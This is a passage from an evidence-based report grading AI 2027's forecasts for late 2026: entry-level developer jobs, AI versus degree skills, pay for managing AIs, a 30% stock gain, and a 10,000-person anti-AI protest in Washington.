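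Other studies find little effect on employment because they measure overall employment rather than employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several that found no widespread loss of AI-exposed jobs, including the Yale Budget Lab's 2025 study, and agree with that finding. In their own data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall among them barely changes the total. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that automation makes software cheaper, which can increase demand enough to create more developer jobs overall. That may be happening, but companies won't necessarily give those jobs to beginners.

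As of December 5, 2026, the forecast of turmoil has been **met**. Young developers' employment has fallen by about a fifth while older developers' has grown, and census data shows a similar gap in the industries where many of them work. "Turmoil" is a strong word for a slow decline in hiring, but it fits the experience of someone looking for a first job. AI is a likely cause, though it is still uncertain how much of the decline it caused.

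### Can AI do everything a degree teaches?

Since 2025, AI has been better than the best students at difficult programming problems. At that year's ICPC, the top university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11.

Whole software tasks are harder for AI agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

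These tasks come from a leading AI company and are harder than most coursework, so an agent that fails them might still pass every ordinary assignment. A final-year project is harder than those assignments because it takes weeks or months. Naam's comparison of AI 2027 with real work at OpenAI and Google also suggests that AI is reliable only on much shorter tasks than the scenario predicted.

A degree also teaches skills that tests of coding agents usually leave out, such as working out what a vague request means, dividing a project among several people and defending a design to someone who disagrees. In most tests, a person has already defined the task and decided what counts as success. Employers seem to value the skills left out. Carpanelli found that firms using AI assistants expected new engineers to be good at communication, collaboration and project management as well as coding. Narayanan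 and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that coding agents will not replace software engineers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some support for AI 2027's focus on degrees. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But those occupations also employ more graduates, and the pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for that.

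The degree claim is **partly met**. AI can do the exercises, but it can't yet be counted on to finish a long project alone.

### Are people who manage AIs making a killing?

If managing AIs paid very well, experienced engineers' pay should probably have risen faster than other people's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay rose slightly faster for older people hired into those jobs.

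Software developers were a partial exception, although not in the way AI 2027 predicted. After ChatGPT came out, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older ones. This could have happened without anyone getting a raise, because average pay among young developers rises if companies stop hiring the lowest-paid ones.

Some people could still be making a lot of money. ADP's figures for base pay leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a well-paid engineer's income. They also don't show who manages AIs, and it isn't clear that experienced engineers are best at managing them. Participants at a software industry retreat, whose conclusions Willison shared in February, thought juniors were better with AI tools because they had no old habits to unlearn. They considered juniors more profitable than ever and were more worried about mid-level engineers.

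The evidence is better for AI 2027's passing remark that AI has created new jobs. Rainey reported that manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by investment in AI, and that construction added 8,000. AI may also be helping some experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew faster in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist them than in those where they don't. But this job growth doesn't show that managing AIs brings a large pay premium.

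The pay claim is **not met** on the available evidence, though data on bonuses and shares could change that. The forecast about software jobs as a whole is therefore **partly met**.

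## The 30% stock market gain and the 10,000-person protest

US stocks have risen about 7% in 2026, far less than the 30% that *AI 2027* forecast. The largest anti-AI rally of the autumn reportedly drew about 1,000 people, compared with 10,000 at the scenario's protest in Washington.

### How far the market has risen

AI 2027 doesn't name a stock index. The S&P 500 is the natural choice, because its roughly 500 large companies make up most of the value of US shares. Its usual headline figure leaves out dividends, which would add only about one percentage point this year.

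The S&P 500 ended 2025 at 6,845.50, so a 30% gain would take it to about 8,899. On Friday, December 4, it fell 1.47% to 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That left it up 6.6% for the year. The table compares it with the Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted heavily toward technology, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies.

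| Index | End of 2025 | December 4, 2026 | Change | Further rise needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,845.50 | 7,297.07 | +6.6% | 22.0% |
| Dow Jones | 48,063.29 | 50,760.79 | +5.6% | 23.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 23,241.99 | 24,186.78 | +4.1% | 24.9% |

The year has 18 trading days left. To gain 22% in that time, the S&P 500 would have to rise an average of 1.1% a day. Its best calendar month since the Second World War was October 1974, when it gained about 16%.

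A 30% year is rare. Since 1957, when the index took its present form, it has gained at least 30% in only four calendar years: 1958, 1975, 1995 and 1997. In 2013 it gained 29.6%. Judged by that record alone, the claim had about a 6% chance of being right.

The stock market was well short of the 30% gain AI 2027 predicted even before AI shares sold off in November. On November 27, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 7.5% in November 2008, so it must have lost less than that this time. It closed at 7,298 on the day of the report, so it ended October no higher than 7,298 ÷ 0.925, or about 7,890. The index was therefore up at most 15% for the year before the sell-off.

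The S&P 500 has risen more than 30% since AI 2027 was published on April 3, 2025. It closed that day at 5,396.52 and is now 35% higher. But that gain took 20 months, and 27 of the 35 points came in 2025. It also depends on a lucky starting date. The index fell 4.8% on the day of publication because of President Trump's new tariffs, and the gain from the previous day's close is only 29%.

As of December 5, 2026, the claim of a 30% gain is **not met**.

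### Did AI companies lead the market?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI assistants lead the stock market. The real companies most like OpenBrain, Anthropic and OpenAI, could hardly have done so, because they were unlisted for most of the year. Anthropic listed its shares only in November. OpenAI is still private and is preparing for a possible listing next year, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

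Investors who wanted to bet on OpenAI had to buy shares in its backers and suppliers, and those shares now rise and fall with OpenAI's fortunes. In Tokyo on December 4, for example, shares of SoftBank, an early investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day. A report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets contributed to the drop, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

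The Nasdaq has done worse than both the S&P 500 and the Dow, though it should have beaten the S&P 500 if AI companies had led the market. In late November it was also behind the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. On December 3, before the latest fall, the Nasdaq had already gained less than the S&P 500, at 6.6% against 8.2%.

The comparison is rough because the Nasdaq contains thousands of companies, so a few AI companies could have had an excellent year while the rest lowered the index's return. AI shares may also have led at some point before November. But the chapter describes late 2026, and by then AI shares were pulling the market down. An hour before the close on December 4, the S&P 500 was down about 1.5% even though more of its companies had risen than fallen, the Associated Press reported.

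Nvidia contributed most to the fall. It closed down 7.81% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, a day after senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have been diverted. Some of the fall was therefore specific to Nvidia. But Broadcom and AMD, two other chip designers, fell by about as much, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% shortly before the close.

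The Associated Press attributed the wider sell-off to doubts about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centers. AI can keep improving even as these doubts about returns grow. In the month of the sell-off, the AI Futures Project sharply raised its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

The claim about who led the market is also **not met**, although Nvidia's own result for the year could soften that verdict.

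### The protests of 2026

The protest claim requires about 10,000 people to attend a single event in Washington, mainly against AI, in the second half of 2026. The table lists this year's main protests. The February march in London is the best documented, though it came too early to count.

| Date | Place | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | About 300 at its peak |
| September 17 | San Francisco | About two dozen |
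| October 20 | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen in San Francisco |
| November 14 | Washington, New York, San Francisco and Paris | Unconfirmed |
| November 21 | Unconfirmed | About 1,000 |
| December 5 | London | Hundreds |

The small rally in September took place outside Dreamforce, a technology conference, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions launched in August, called a national walkout for October to demand a freeze on AI development. Its event page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partner organizations, including the Women's March and National Nurses United. But only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

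The November 14 march is the closest match to the forecast, because it was specifically about AI and was held in Washington as well as other cities. Organizers timed it to President Trump's trip to China, where he was due to meet Xi Jinping, and demanded that the two leaders agree to stop the AI arms race. *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, a listing in the activist events calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, gives a planned Paris route from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The listing also mentions the Washington march, but it was published beforehand, so it doesn't show how many people came.

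Other evidence makes a crowd of 10,000 very unlikely. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, held a rally a week later that drew around 1,000 people. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that PauseAI called this its largest to date. PauseAI's French branch had helped organize the Paris march on the 14th. If PauseAI also helped with the Washington march, that one must have been smaller than 1,000 too. Other groups may have run it without PauseAI, but 10,000 people would have been ten times PauseAI's record, and Mills does not mention a crowd of that size when describing the autumn's growing protests.

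The location of PauseAI's rally is unconfirmed, but this doesn't affect the grade, because 1,000 people would be a clear miss even in Washington. The count is less certain, because Mills writes for a small AI news site and gives no independent source for it or for the "hundreds" who marched to Downing Street on December 5.

### One march, four counts

Estimates of the crowd at February's march in London differed widely. About 300 people were there at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition*, whose reporter walked with them. PauseAI (2026), one of the two main organizers, reported "more than 300" in its press release. Pull the Plug, the other, put the total at 500. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands of other people".

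The first three counts are compatible. Pull the Plug counted everyone who came at any point in the day, even those who only joined the discussion after the march. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, explained in *one year of pauseai uk* (Miller, 2026) that the group usually reports the largest number present at one time. He called the 300 "highly uncertain" because the crowd had grown too big for anyone to see all at once.

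"Thousands" is much harder to believe. It means at least 2,000, or about seven times the estimate of the peak. Organizers usually have a reason to exaggerate, yet both main organizers gave much lower figures. The volunteer was probably describing how large the march felt from inside it.

Graders should use peak attendance, because that is what people usually picture when they read about a 10,000-person protest. If the ratio from London held, a protest that peaked at 6,000 people could total 10,000 over the day. No protest this year was close enough for the choice of measure to change the verdict.

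### Data centers and totals across cities

People have also protested against AI in many other places, mainly by opposing data centers. That movement is large enough to affect elections, as Politics and Rights Review's *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (2026) describes. Should it count toward the forecast?

A data center protest could count if it took place in Washington and its main demand concerned AI. Most take place elsewhere, because people protest where a company wants to build. Many also make demands that aren't mainly about AI, since someone can oppose a data center over its water use or its effect on electricity bills without objecting to chatbots. The two causes overlap, though. The protesters outside OpenAI's office in October carried signs about water and about the power of big technology companies, and Transformer found that people at the London march often brought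 up data centers.

AI 2027 describes one protest in one city, so adding up crowds from different cities would change the prediction. Even the combined total probably fell short of 10,000. To reach that number, the October walkout would have needed an average of 200 people at each of its 50 locations. If the San Francisco rally was typical, the national total was about 50 × 24 = 1,200.

As of December 5, 2026, the forecast of a 10,000-person protest in Washington has not come true. A march of that size could still happen before the end of the year, but it would be about ten times as large as PauseAI's biggest rally.

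### Why so few people march

Many Americans are worried about AI, so public opinion isn't what limits the protests. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure from a September poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, included in an Our World in Data comparison of surveys, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

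If 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, that is about 170 million people, and one in 17,000 of them would be enough for a march of 10,000. AI 2027 was right that many people would be worried, but widespread worry can still be too weak to make people attend a protest.

AI 2027 mentions the protest right after saying that people fear for their jobs. Some protesters in London shared that fear: Transformer describes a speaker leading the crowd in a chant about whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, and illustrators who were afraid that AI would replace them. But people with that fear don't always join a protest. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer met a lawyer who used AI every day to draft documents, thought it sometimes wrote better than he did and was worried about his own job. He was there only because he had seen the march going by and was curious.

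Even people who agree with the protesters may need persuading to march. *you should come to the ai protest*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a march in San Francisco, addressed readers who shared the cause but had doubts about marching, some of which its author had also felt. The post assured readers that their friends would be there and that the march would be legal, nonviolent and escorted by police.

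Miller's more practical explanation is that turnout depends heavily on how much work goes into organizing. A PauseAI protest in February 2025 was unusually small, which Miller attributed to having been too busy to prepare it properly. PauseAI's British branch had about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of work a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. A group that size can't easily bring 10,000 people to a march, regardless of poll results. Miller was describing London, which has had larger AI protests than any other city, so organizers in Washington may well have had even fewer people to call on.

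The movement also has to hold together people with different worries. Some fear that AI will one day kill everyone, while others care more about harms already happening, such as surveillance or the use of artists' work without permission. The two camps have often been at odds. Transformer saw the London march as an early sign that they could work together, since PauseAI belongs to the first camp and Pull the Plug mostly to the second.

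Much of the opposition to AI in the United States is local. In *American opposition to AI grows*, Bryan Alexander (2026) quotes a Democratic pollster who called the resistance to data centers "very much a bottom up, organic movement". Alexander heard much the same from a state representative, who had learned of the anger directly from residents. People angry about a data center in their own county can complain to a council or a state legislator, so they have little reason to travel to Washington.

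Local campaigns can grow into huge marches. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) compares the opposition to AI with the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s. In 1980 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists in western Massachusetts put the idea on the ballot in three state Senate districts, and 59% of voters approved it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Similar votes followed across roughly a third of the American electorate. In June 1982, an estimated one million people marched in New York.

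The freeze movement had advantages that AI protesters still lack. It had one simple demand and the support of churches, which one historian of the movement considers its most important backers. Irreplaceable has copied the demand and signed up large partner organizations, but it was less than three months old when it held its October walkout. If Irreplaceable grew as fast as the freeze movement did, its biggest march would come in late 2028.

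PauseAI's own growth points to a similar date. Miller sketched a future in which its protests double in size every seven months, and a commenter calculated that 300 people in early 2026 would then become about 10,000 by February 2029. Growing from the 1,000 people at the November rally to 10,000 would take 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months, which gives a date of October 2028. Miller agreed that the seven-month figure was only a rough illustration, partly because PauseAI had shared the February march with another group. Growth could be much faster after a serious accident. In Miller's most hopeful scenario, a million people march in Westminster after an AI catastrophe has frightened the public.
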